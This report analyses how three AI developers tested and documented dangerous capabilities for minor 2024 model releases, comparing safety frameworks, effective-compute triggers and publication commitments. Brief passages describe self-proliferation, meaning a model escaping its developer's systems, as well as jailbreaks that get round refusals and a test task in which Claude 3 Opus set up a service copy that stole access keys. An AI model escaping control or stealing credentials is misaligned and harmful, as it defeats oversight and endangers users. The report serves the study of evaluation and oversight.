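# How AI developers documented dangerous-capability testing for minor and smaller model releases in 2024

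## Background: safety frameworks, model cards and the minor releases of 2024

AI developers test many of their large models for abilities that could help cause severe harm, such as giving guidance on biological weapons or breaking into computer networks. By May 2024, three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had each published a policy on when they would run these tests and how they would respond to worrying results. They also published reports on the models they released, devoting the most space to their most capable models.

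Between June and December 2024, the same companies released five minor or smaller models and published much less about their dangerous capabilities. Whether the companies were entitled to publish less depends on what each had promised and on the purpose of the tests and documents.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, a group that included staff of all three developers, described the method at length in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyberattack, weapons acquisition, manipulation and self-proliferation, meaning a model's ability to escape its developer's systems, earn money and run copies of itself. They defined extreme harm as damage on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of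 dollars.

They treated this separately from alignment, which concerns whether a model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Their rule of thumb is that a developer should treat even a well-behaved model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm once someone misused it or it acted against its developer's intentions.

Many of the tests are question sets. In the Virology Capabilities Test, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, a model troubleshoots laboratory protocols and its score is compared with those of human experts. In other tests, the model works as an agent on tasks that take many steps. Human uplift studies compare the performance of people who use the model with that of people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search.

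*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question of danger as how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harm, compared with the tools that actor already has. A high score does not by itself establish a danger, because the same advice may be of little use to a novice without a laboratory but very useful to a trained team that lacks one step.

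A low score needs just as much care, because it may understate what a model can do. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test, but a user may later find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) to bring out the most a model can do. Testers who neglect it may significantly underestimate a model, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of company policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's 2023 policy called for tests on versions of a model fine-tuned for misuse, with no safeguards in place. Under Anthropic's policy of October 2024, testers were to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the model were possible.

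The format of a test can affect whether it shows a difference between models. OpenAI gave o1 and the later o3 a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and both scored 59%. SecureBio then asked the same models to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. An insensitive test can thus make a new model look no more capable than the one before it, and developers often rely on that comparison when they decide to test a minor release less.

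### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on when it tests models for dangerous capabilities and what it does if it finds them. The first, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), appeared in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) came out on 17 May 2024. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with such a policy.

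The frameworks all tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. Each company names a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it commits to stronger safeguards, and promises to test whether its models are approaching that level. The safeguards protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and limit misuse by customers through refusals, monitoring or restricted access. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the company promises to hold back deployment, further development or both, or to put interim protections in place.

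Each company has its own vocabulary for this:

- Anthropic sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 was the standard for all its models in 2024, and ASL-3 is the stricter set above it. One threshold for ASL-3, in the 2025 wording, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- OpenAI's 2023 framework graded risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical, both before and after safeguards. The company could deploy only models at Medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those at High or below.
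- Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). The first set covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, with "early warning evaluations" meant to flag a model before it reaches a level.

Every framework also has an evaluation trigger, the condition under which a new round of tests is due. In 2024 all three companies based this trigger partly on effective compute, which measures how far a model has been scaled by combining training compute with gains from better algorithms.

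Two facts affect how strictly these promises should be read. First, the companies wrote the frameworks themselves and could revise them. METR's 2025 survey lists California's Senate Bill 53 and a European code of practice alongside the frameworks, but both came later. Second, the developers regarded the worst dangers as still some way off. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's policy in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. They described the risks it addresses as beyond the reach of models at the time, and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025.

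### Model cards, system cards and addenda

Model cards predate safety frameworks and were designed to address bias rather than dangerous capabilities. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- to two-page record of its intended uses, performance and limits. They wanted results broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type, and their worked examples were a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. They also wanted the card to state which version of the model it describes and how that version differs from previous ones, which applies directly to upgrades.

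Developers of large models kept the name "model card" but widened the contents to include safety tests. Some prefer the term "system card". According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a model card, strictly speaking, covers only the model, and a system card covers the product around it, including parts such as filters and tools, but in practice each kind of document includes some of what belongs in the other. Developers use both as the public record of their safety testing, which is what matters here.

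An addendum extends an earlier card instead of replacing it. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) is a single card for three models of different sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and a note on its first page lists two addenda from later that year. Developers do not have to use this shorter format for a less capable model. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reported a full set of RSP evaluations, although Anthropic said the upgrade did not advance the company's capability frontier.

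### What a full disclosure contains

No widely used standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations existed in 2024. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, later drew one up for chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It grades the reporting and leaves the quality of the tests aside. Most of it carries over to other kinds of danger, and in condensed form it asks a developer to tell the reader:

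- which domains it tested, and what route to harm each test bears on;
- the method, including the number and type of tasks, the grading, and the exact version of the model;
- the elicitation, including whether safeguards were active during the test;
- the scores, with their uncertainty and a comparison such as human experts' results;
- the threshold, meaning the result that would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out;
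- the conclusion, and how the evidence supports it.

The exact model version tested deserves particular attention. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a more general reporting scheme, has developers state whether their results come from a version other than the released one. For a minor release, the results may even come from a different model, if the developer argues that a more capable related model has already passed testing.

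Holding a 2024 document to every criterion in the standard would be unfair, since even much fuller reports from 2025 fall short. Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed then available. They found seven criteria that none of the three met, including those calling for an example question and full details of elicitation. On the test each report documented best, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23 and the Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19.

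Some of the gaps limited what readers could learn. The Gemini report, for example, compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outperformed the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. A fair but more modest standard for the 2024 releases is whether the developer addressed each of the six points at all.

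### The minor releases of 2024

"Minor" describes a model's place in its developer's range, not its abilities. A smaller model in an existing family shares the family name, costs less to run and usually ranks below a larger model. An upgrade under the same name replaces a model that customers already use, so the change is easy to overlook. A preview lets outsiders try a model before its general release, so it is debatable when the documentation is due.

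| Release | Developer | Date | Kind | Accompanying document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Mid-sized model in an existing family | Addendum to the Claude 3 model card |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 18 July 2024 | Smaller model in an existing family | Launch post, referring to a forthcoming system card for GPT-4o |
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 | Upgrade under the same name | Second addendum to the Claude 3 model card |
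| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Anthropic | Announced 22 October, available 4 November 2024 | Smaller model in an existing family | The same second addendum |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | December 2024 | Preview before general release | Model card, April 2025 |

The June model fits its label loosely. Sonnet is the middle size in Anthropic's range, and the company's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* presents the model as an evolution of the Claude 3 family, but also as better than Claude 3 Opus, until then its most capable model. Haiku has two dates because Anthropic promised it for later in October in *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), while Amazon (2024) recorded its general availability on the Bedrock cloud service on 4 November.

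### Why a minor release can matter

A model can become more capable without a larger training run. After initially training a model on a very large body of text, developers fine-tune it, often with human feedback. METR notes that this post-training, along with better prompts and added tools, can improve capabilities substantially. Sometimes performance improves without any change to the model itself. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance.

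They therefore recommended that developers evaluate any update that could increase risk before launching it, and repeat the whole process for large changes. They suggested two measures of a change's size, neither of which depends on the model's name or price: the amount of additional training as a share of the original, and the improvement on key benchmarks.

Price also matters because it affects how many people use a model. OpenAI priced *GPT‑4o mini* (2024) more than 60% below GPT-3.5 Turbo for developers, and the new model replaced GPT-3.5 for ChatGPT's free users on launch day. If a cheap model has dangerous abilities, it makes them available to more people than an expensive flagship would.

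However, developers have a reasonable case for testing weaker models less. Thorough tests take time and expert labour, and if a more capable model has stayed below the thresholds, a weaker related model should too. This inference is only as good as the tests on the stronger model, and it fails if the supposedly weaker model is better at something dangerous.

### A duty to test and a duty to publish

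The commitments that sixteen companies, including all three developers here, accepted at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024 treat testing and public reporting separately. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) presents the relevant clauses together. In Commitment I, the companies agree to assess the risks of their frontier models across the AI lifecycle. In Commitment VII, they agree to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of the other commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. The exception applies only to publication, and transparency about how a company carries out its commitments is a looser obligation than a report on each model.

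Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some results. Shevlane and colleagues warn that test questions and elicitation techniques could help someone build or elicit the capabilities being tested, and that early results could alert competitors and lead them to launch their own models sooner. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. These are reasons to withhold the contents of a test, but they hardly apply to the fact that it took place, its date or its general conclusion.

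Publishing test results also lets outsiders check whether the tests were any good. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, adds that it makes a developer accountable for interpreting the results well and acting on them. Without published results, a reader who finds nothing about biological weapons in a model card cannot tell whether the company ran no test, ran one but didn't publish the result, or relied on a test of another model.

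## When each company's rules called for new tests and for publication

Four documents applied to the five releases. Anthropic's first RSP, from September 2023, was in force when Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024. A new version took effect on 15 October 2024, a week before the company announced the upgraded Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework covered GPT-4o mini. Google DeepMind had published its framework about seven months before Gemini 2.0 Flash, but had set early 2025 as its deadline for implementing it. All three companies tied further testing partly to effective compute, so the definition of that term affects which releases needed new tests.

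### Effective compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is by itself a poor guide to the model's ability, because developers keep finding methods that get better results from the same number of operations. Effective compute is the amount of compute the developer would have needed to reach the same performance with the old methods.

Let f(C) be the performance that a baseline model's methods would reach with training compute C. Researchers estimate f from the trend across models of different sizes. Let C₀ be the compute used to train the baseline model. A new model with performance P has an effective compute of C\*, where f(C\*) = P, and the increase over the baseline is K = C\*/C₀. If a developer doubles its training compute and its new methods make each operation as effective as 1.5 operations with the old methods, K is 2 × 1.5 = 3.

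A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives essentially this definition of effective compute. The company planned to measure performance on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to its capability thresholds, such as coding and science. Anthropic (2023) had suggested a more general measure, cross-entropy loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* combines model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute into one figure. Google DeepMind estimated that a 6x increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. This is roughly consistent with the dataset growing in proportion to the model, because training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two and the square root of 6 is about 2.4. OpenAI used the term without defining it.

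Effective compute depends on performance, so a model's size alone does not determine whether the rules call for new tests. A small model that performs as well as an older large one has the same effective compute, even if it took far less computing power to train.

Anthropic's 2024 definition concerns the pretrained model before any fine-tuning, so an upgrade whose gains all come from post-training may show no increase under this definition. The 2023 definition also included better fine-tuning techniques.

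Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), pointed out that developers cannot observe effective compute directly and have to infer it from benchmarks, which makes the figure noisy. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and said it might switch to another metric. An outsider would need the developer's own scaling trend and test data to check that a model had stayed below the 4x threshold.

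### The conditions for a new round of tests

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every 4x jump in effective compute, even if the jump came in the middle of a training run. It also promised an evaluation every three months, to keep up with improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The policy made no exception for smaller models or upgrades, but it let Anthropic begin with a simple test, such as multiple choice, and go on to harder tests only if the model did well.

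The 4x figure was part of a safety margin. Anthropic intended its tests to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, with a 6x gap in effective compute between the warning point and the level of concern. If a model fell just short of the warning point in one round of tests, effective compute could grow by at most 4x before the next round, which would still leave the model below the level of concern. The margin works only if the company counts the 4x from the last model it tested.

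In October 2024 Anthropic split the process into two stages. In a preliminary assessment, staff check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment. It counts as such if it meets either of two conditions:

- its performance on automated tests in risk-relevant domains corresponds to 4x or more in effective compute;
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have accumulated.

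Anthropic measured the second condition in calendar time because it had no metric for such gains. Under the policy, "no further testing is necessary" for a model that meets neither condition. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, may still order a comprehensive assessment.

For that assessment, Anthropic undertook to map the likely routes to harm, test versions of the model without safety training, allow for the fine-tuning and expert prompting a realistic attacker could use, and forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of tests. It hoped to finish within about a month after a model met either condition. Staff would then write up the findings in a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would decide whether the model was far enough from the thresholds. This version of the policy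 set no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic promised to test for them before or after deployment.

Read literally, the six-month condition makes any new model "notably more capable" once six months have passed since the last comprehensive assessment, even if the new model is plainly weaker than the one assessed. On a narrower reading, the six months apply to the fine-tuning that a particular model has received, so the count starts over for a newly trained small model. The text supports either reading. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic left the interpretation to the same officer or the chief executive.

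On paper, OpenAI set itself the strictest condition. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), it promised to run evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", before, during and after training. This included any increase in effective compute above 2x and any major algorithmic breakthrough. A smaller increase in compute therefore also calls for tests if the change in capability is more than trivial. OpenAI set no calendar interval for evaluations, although its Preparedness team was to report every month to an internal advisory group, the company's leadership and the board.

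The framework is less clear about a smaller version of an existing model. OpenAI did not define "non-trivial" or say which model a change should be measured against. A smaller model is mostly less capable than the flagship, and OpenAI wrote that its procedural commitments take effect when risk in a tracked category increases. The company's own summary promised evaluation of "all our frontier models" (quoted at the time by Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*), and a small model may not be one.

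However, OpenAI limited deployment to models that scored Medium or below after safeguards, so every model it deployed needed a score, whatever its size. The framework did not specify whether that score could come from tests of another model.

Google DeepMind wrote that it was "aiming to evaluate our models every 6x in effective compute" and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design its early warning evaluations so that a model would trigger them before it came within 6x in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a Critical Capability Level. This safety margin equals the interval between tests, whereas the margin in Anthropic's 2023 design was slightly larger than its interval.

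The main criticism of this cadence is that Google DeepMind aimed to follow it but did not commit to it. The company described the framework as exploratory, wrote throughout of what it aimed or expected to do, and never used the word "commit". Because the start date was later, it could also have released a model in December 2024 without any of these tests and without breaking any promise in the framework.

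Google DeepMind described its plans as aims, while Anthropic and OpenAI wrote what they "will" do. Labeling plans as plans has some merit, but outsiders cannot hold a company to an aim as they can to a statement of what it will do. Google DeepMind also mentioned evaluations for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks that it was already running outside the framework.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has fully tested Model A. It then trains Model B with 3x the effective compute of Model A, and Model C with 3x that of Model B, or 9x that of Model A. Suppose also that this all happens within a few weeks, so no time-based condition applies.

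| Rule | Model B (3x Model A) | Model C (9x Model A) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | No test due | Test due during training, on passing 4x |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | No comprehensive assessment due | Comprehensive assessment due |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Test due | Test due |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | No test due | Test due, as an aim |

OpenAI would have to test both models, and the other two companies would have to test only Model C. This result depends on comparing Model C with Model A. If a company compared each new model only with the one before it, it would find a 3x increase every time and never reach 4x or 6x. After five such increases, its newest model would have 243 times the effective compute of the last one it had tested.

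In October 2024, Anthropic specified that increases are measured from the last comprehensively assessed model, so small increases add up across releases. Its 2023 policy and Google DeepMind's framework use only the word "every". Both are still most naturally read as cumulative, since their safety margins would otherwise fail. OpenAI's threshold is low enough that a single 3x step would require new tests, but only the phrase about non-trivial changes would cover a series of 1.5x steps.

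If Model B came out four months after the tests on Model A, Anthropic would have to run a new test under its 2023 rule, and Google DeepMind's aim would call for one too, assuming that fine-tuning had gone on throughout. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, Model B would still need only the preliminary assessment. A smaller model in the same family, with half of Model A's effective compute, would never meet a compute condition, so whether it needed a test would depend entirely on the calendar conditions and on OpenAI's looser wording.

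### From multiples to months

Growth rates in Anthropic's 2024 policy allow a rough conversion between a multiple of effective compute and a period of time. Anthropic used these rates to define a capability threshold for models that dramatically speed up AI development. It estimated that between 2018 and early 2024, the compute used for frontier models grew 4.2x a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8x, and post-training improvements added a further 3x. The first two figures come from the research group Epoch AI, and the third is Anthropic's informal estimate.

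Excluding post-training, effective compute grew by 4.2 × 2.8, or about 11.8x a year. At that rate, a K-fold increase takes 12 × ln K / ln 11.8 months. These results are illustrative and are not part of any company's rule.

| Rule | Compute condition | Months to reach it at average growth | Calendar condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Above 2x | 3.4 | None |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 6.7 | Three months |
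| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 6.7 | Six months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 8.7 | Three months of fine-tuning |

Anthropic's 2023 definition also counted gains from fine-tuning, so the fairer figure for that rule is 4.7 months, which includes the third growth rate. With either figure, the calendar condition is reached before the compute condition in every rule that has one. At an average pace, then, whether a release between two flagships needed new tests would usually depend on the calendar condition.

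An average pace is a strong assumption, though. The rates are based on the industry's largest models over six years, but a single company's models arrive in irregular steps. A small model or a fine-tuned upgrade may not follow the trend at all.

With all three rates combined, effective compute grew about 35x a year, which is 2.4x in three months and 5.9x in six. By moving from three months to six, Anthropic allowed for more than twice as much progress between tests, and 5.9x is almost the entire 6x safety margin in its first policy. The 2024 policy no longer specified a margin. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to say how large one should be, and asked its staff for informal forecasts instead.

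### Why Anthropic moved from three months to six

Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that the three-month cadence had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over "more comprehensive testing and improving methodologies". The company had just completed its first review of how well it had followed the policy. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had used the extra days to improve them. The review also found that models might have performed slightly better on some evaluations with standard techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

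Anthropic's argument for testing every six months instead of every three is plausible, because thorough elicitation takes time and a team that must start again every three months has little left to develop better methods. The three-day lapse is weaker support, because a company can correct a missed deadline without doubling the interval. The findings about elicitation are more relevant to Anthropic's stated reason because they concern the quality of the tests.

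Stein-Perlman described the new rule as weaker than the old one and objected mainly to the word "routinely". Anthropic promised to carry out preliminary assessments routinely but did not say how often. If it did one at five and a half months and the next at seven and a half, the comprehensive assessment would begin well after six months without breaching the text. A member of Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team replied in the comments on the post that the policy already amounted to an assessment at least every six months. Another commenter thought the six-month limit was meant to apply to starting the tests, whereas the old three-month limit had applied to finishing them.

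Stein-Perlman accepted that Anthropic probably intended to leave no more than six months between tests, and he thought that was fine for the time being. He worried that once models came closer to the thresholds, tests from the past six months might no longer be enough to show that a new release was safe. He would then want companies to test the final model before deployment, though he conceded that this delays releases and tempts companies to rush.

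The change matters most for minor releases. A new flagship is likely to exceed the 4x threshold and need a comprehensive assessment regardless of how much time has passed. A smaller model or an upgrade released four or five months after the last assessment would have needed tests under the 2023 rule but may not need them under the 2024 rule.

### What the companies promised to publish

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to publish model cards for "significant new models", describing their capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses. It also promised to share evaluation results publicly after deployment "where possible", either in the first model card or later if a delay served "a broad safety interest". Anthropic set no deadline for either and did not define "significant", so an upgrade under an existing name might count as a significant new model or as a revision of an old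 one.

The 2024 policy repeats the sentence about model cards almost word for word. It replaces the general promise to share results with a commitment to release "key information related to the evaluation and deployment of our models", excluding sensitive details. This includes summaries of Capability Reports when Anthropic deploys a model, and plans for current and future comprehensive assessments. Anthropic expected to post updates at least every six to twelve months. It also expected to describe, where possible, the test results that would show a model was no longer safe under ASL-2, which readers would need to judge how close a model had come to that point.

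Anthropic's promises to publish follow the same two stages as its testing. It writes a Capability Report only after a comprehensive assessment. If a model is not "notably more capable", there is no report to summarise, and the policy does not separately require Anthropic to publish the preliminary assessment. The policy still calls for a model card if the model counts as significant and new. Its broad promise to publish key information could also cover a preliminary assessment, but does not mention one. Anthropic could therefore comply with its policy while telling the public very little about why it had not tested a model further.

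OpenAI's framework centres on a Scorecard, a regularly updated record of the risk level in each tracked category before and after safeguards. OpenAI did not promise in the framework to publish the Scorecard. Under the heading "Internal visibility", it wrote that reports and decisions would be visible to the board and within the company, with some redactions. It also promised that independent third parties would audit the Scorecard evaluations, at intervals set by its advisory group or when the leadership or board asked, but it did not promise to publish the auditors' findings.

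Even so, readers had reason to expect to see the Scorecard. OpenAI called the framework a "living document" and listed the Scorecard as one of its three sections, in which "we will indicate our current assessments" of risk. Because the framework was public, a completed Scorecard in that section would have been public too. The published version had only a template, with invented ratings and the letter X in place of scores. OpenAI also listed system cards among its existing safety practices, but did not commit to one for each model. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* described publication with each frontier model release as something the company would "continue" to do.

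In its first framework, Google DeepMind promised to publish substantive revisions of the framework itself, but did not mention publishing test results or announcing that a model had reached a threshold. It was "exploring internal policies" on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" if a model did, and would also explore how to involve independent third parties. Any duty to report publicly on a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash would have to come from commitments that Google made elsewhere.

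### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted a set of voluntary commitments from the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) has the clearest promise of publication in any of these texts. The companies agreed to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover the companies' safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as they could responsibly publish the results. They should also include the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. OpenAI presented its framework as another way to meet these commitments, and Anthropic wrote that its policy helped to satisfy them.

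The words "within scope" narrow the promise a good deal, because a clause on scope limits every mention of particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave the example of models more powerful than any released at the time, a group that included GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien called this explicit focus on frontier models notable.

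The scope of the promise depends on whether the "current" frontier stays where it was in July 2023. If it does, a company must report on every significant new model that is more powerful overall than GPT-4 was then, even a small one released in 2024. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, seems to have read the scope this way, noting that the commitments would not apply to systems no more capable than GPT-4. If the frontier instead moves as companies release better models, the promise covers only models that lead the whole industry when released, and few minor releases do.

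The list of named models and the phrase "currently released" support the reading in which the frontier is fixed. However, the companies meant the commitments to last until regulation replaced them, and with a fixed frontier they would eventually have covered even quite modest models, which fits poorly with their stated focus. Under both readings, the word "overall" limits the scope, so a small model that beats the frontier only in coding is not covered.

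The Seoul commitments of May 2024 set a slightly lower bar, since a model only has to match the best models to qualify. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The definition names no models or date, so the standard rises as the field advances. A model that its developer ranks below its flagship will usually fall short of the standard, but a mid-sized model that outperforms the previous flagship may well meet it.

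The companies promised to assess the risks of models within this definition before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also affirmed that they would follow current best practices, including publicly reporting "model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". Unlike the White House text, that list does not mention dangerous-capability results by name.

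Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. All three developers had already done so. The companies also agreed to share more detailed information that was too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". The text sets no deadline for this sharing and does not require it for each model.

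## Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: tested although Anthropic said its rule did not require it

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was Anthropic's new mid-range model, but it beat the company's largest, Claude 3 Opus, on every standard benchmark Anthropic reported for both. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 59.4% against 50.4% for Opus. Legal experts comparing the two preferred the new model 82% of the time. In its launch post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Anthropic described a "leap in intelligence" and said the model remained at ASL-2.

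Anthropic wrote an addendum to the Claude 3 model card instead of a new card because the model was "an evolution of the Claude 3 model family". The addendum's safety section is one page long.

An addendum works well when the methods have not changed, because readers can look them up in the original card. The methods for most of the ordinary benchmarks had not changed, but those for the dangerous-capability evaluations had. Since testing Opus, Anthropic had refined its threat models (its accounts of how a model could lead to harm) and designed "new and better evaluations". Readers therefore could not learn from the original card how the June tests worked, and the single page in the addendum contained little more detail.

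### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Opus but "does not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold" at which, under its 2023 policy, the company would run its full evaluation protocol. It had already run this protocol on Opus. Anthropic said it tested the new model anyway because it still had much to learn about evaluations, and regular testing would improve its methods for later, more capable models. It also cited its voluntary commitments to the White House, the G7 and the Seoul summit, which it summarised as a promise of targeted testing before any major release.

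Opus was the weaker model, so its results could provide only indirect evidence that a stronger model was safe. If Opus was below the warning point and the policy's 6x safety margin was sound, a model with less than 4x the effective compute of Opus should still have been below the dangerous level.

This argument depends on how far the new model had moved beyond Opus and on whether the 6x margin was real. Anthropic said the gap between the models was under 4x but published no more precise estimate. In October 2024, it disclosed that in one domain, which it did not name, it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the 6x margin and had relied instead on "empirical observations and rough predictions".

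The voluntary commitments gave Anthropic a stronger reason to test than it suggested. In Seoul, a month before the release, it had promised to assess models that match or exceed the most advanced ones before deploying them. By its own figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on GPQA (59.4% against 53.6%) and on the HumanEval coding problems (92.0% against 90.2%), though it trailed on a mathematics benchmark (71.1% against 76.6%). A model at that level fits any ordinary reading of the Seoul definition, so Anthropic had committed to some testing before release, regardless of what its own policy required.

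### The tests and their thresholds

Anthropic tested the model in three domains. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, it ran automated tests of the model's knowledge and measured how much the model helped non-experts with related tasks. For cybersecurity, it used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system. For autonomy, it asked the model to write code as good as a software engineer's and checked the code with prewritten tests.

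In each domain, Anthropic set numerical "thresholds of concern" in advance as conservative signs that a model was getting close to needing ASL-3 safeguards. If the model exceeded them, the company planned to convene its Responsible Scaling Officer, the leaders of its evaluations and outside experts to decide whether to test more intensively or strengthen the protections. Setting thresholds in advance makes a bad result harder to explain away, but Anthropic did not publish the values, so readers could not judge whether they were conservative.

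Anthropic disclosed more about refusals, which can hide what a model knows. It measured how often the model refused in different subjects and found that refusals made the model substantially less useful for clearly harmful requests. It then used internal research techniques to get answers without refusals, to estimate how a version trained only to be helpful would have performed. It warned that the results might still be too low, because the model's training could lead it to hedge where it did not refuse.

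The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, tested a near-final version before release and shared its results with its US counterpart. METR did an initial exploration of the model's abilities relevant to autonomy.

Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called giving the institute access before launch a rare move. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, suspected that this access was as shallow as possible. He reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access, and noted that it had described its techniques for avoiding refusals as internal. His inference is reasonable, but it relies on what Anthropic did not say. If he was right, refusals may have lowered the institute's results too. The addendum includes no findings from either organisation.

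Anthropic reported its own findings in three sentences. It said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more capable than Opus in areas relevant to risk, that the increase was consistent with the "incremental training and elicitation techniques" applied to it, and that it had not exceeded the thresholds. It gave no scores for any dangerous-capability evaluation and did not disclose the number of tasks or human participants.

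### The fuller account of Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic had published far more about Opus. It gave the main results in the Claude 3 model card in March 2024 and released a separate evaluation report in May.

| | Claude 3 Opus, March and May 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy tasks | Five, each described | Coding tasks, number not given |
| Autonomy threshold | Half the tasks, with at least a 10% success rate on each | Not given |
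| Biology threshold | Accuracy gain above 25% for non-experts over Google alone, or a 25% jump over Claude 2.1 on one of two question sets | Not given |
| Cyber threshold | Success at least once in five tries in two of six classes of challenge, with experts confirming the skill | Not given |
| Results | Some scores, with an account of the failures | No threshold exceeded |
| Forecast | Chance of crossing a warning line after three more months of elicitation work | None |

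Opus failed at least three of the five autonomy tasks. It passed a simplified version of one, which required setting up a copy of Anthropic's service that would steal customers' access keys. It also scored 30% on a task that involved finding a software vulnerability, but Anthropic's advisers were not worried because it had needed substantial hints.

In the biology trial, people who used Opus without safeguards were somewhat more accurate than people with only internet search. Anthropic called this uplift minor but did not give its size, even in this fuller account. Opus did worse than the older Claude 2.1 on some questions about biological design, which Anthropic took as a sign that its testing might not have shown everything Opus could do.

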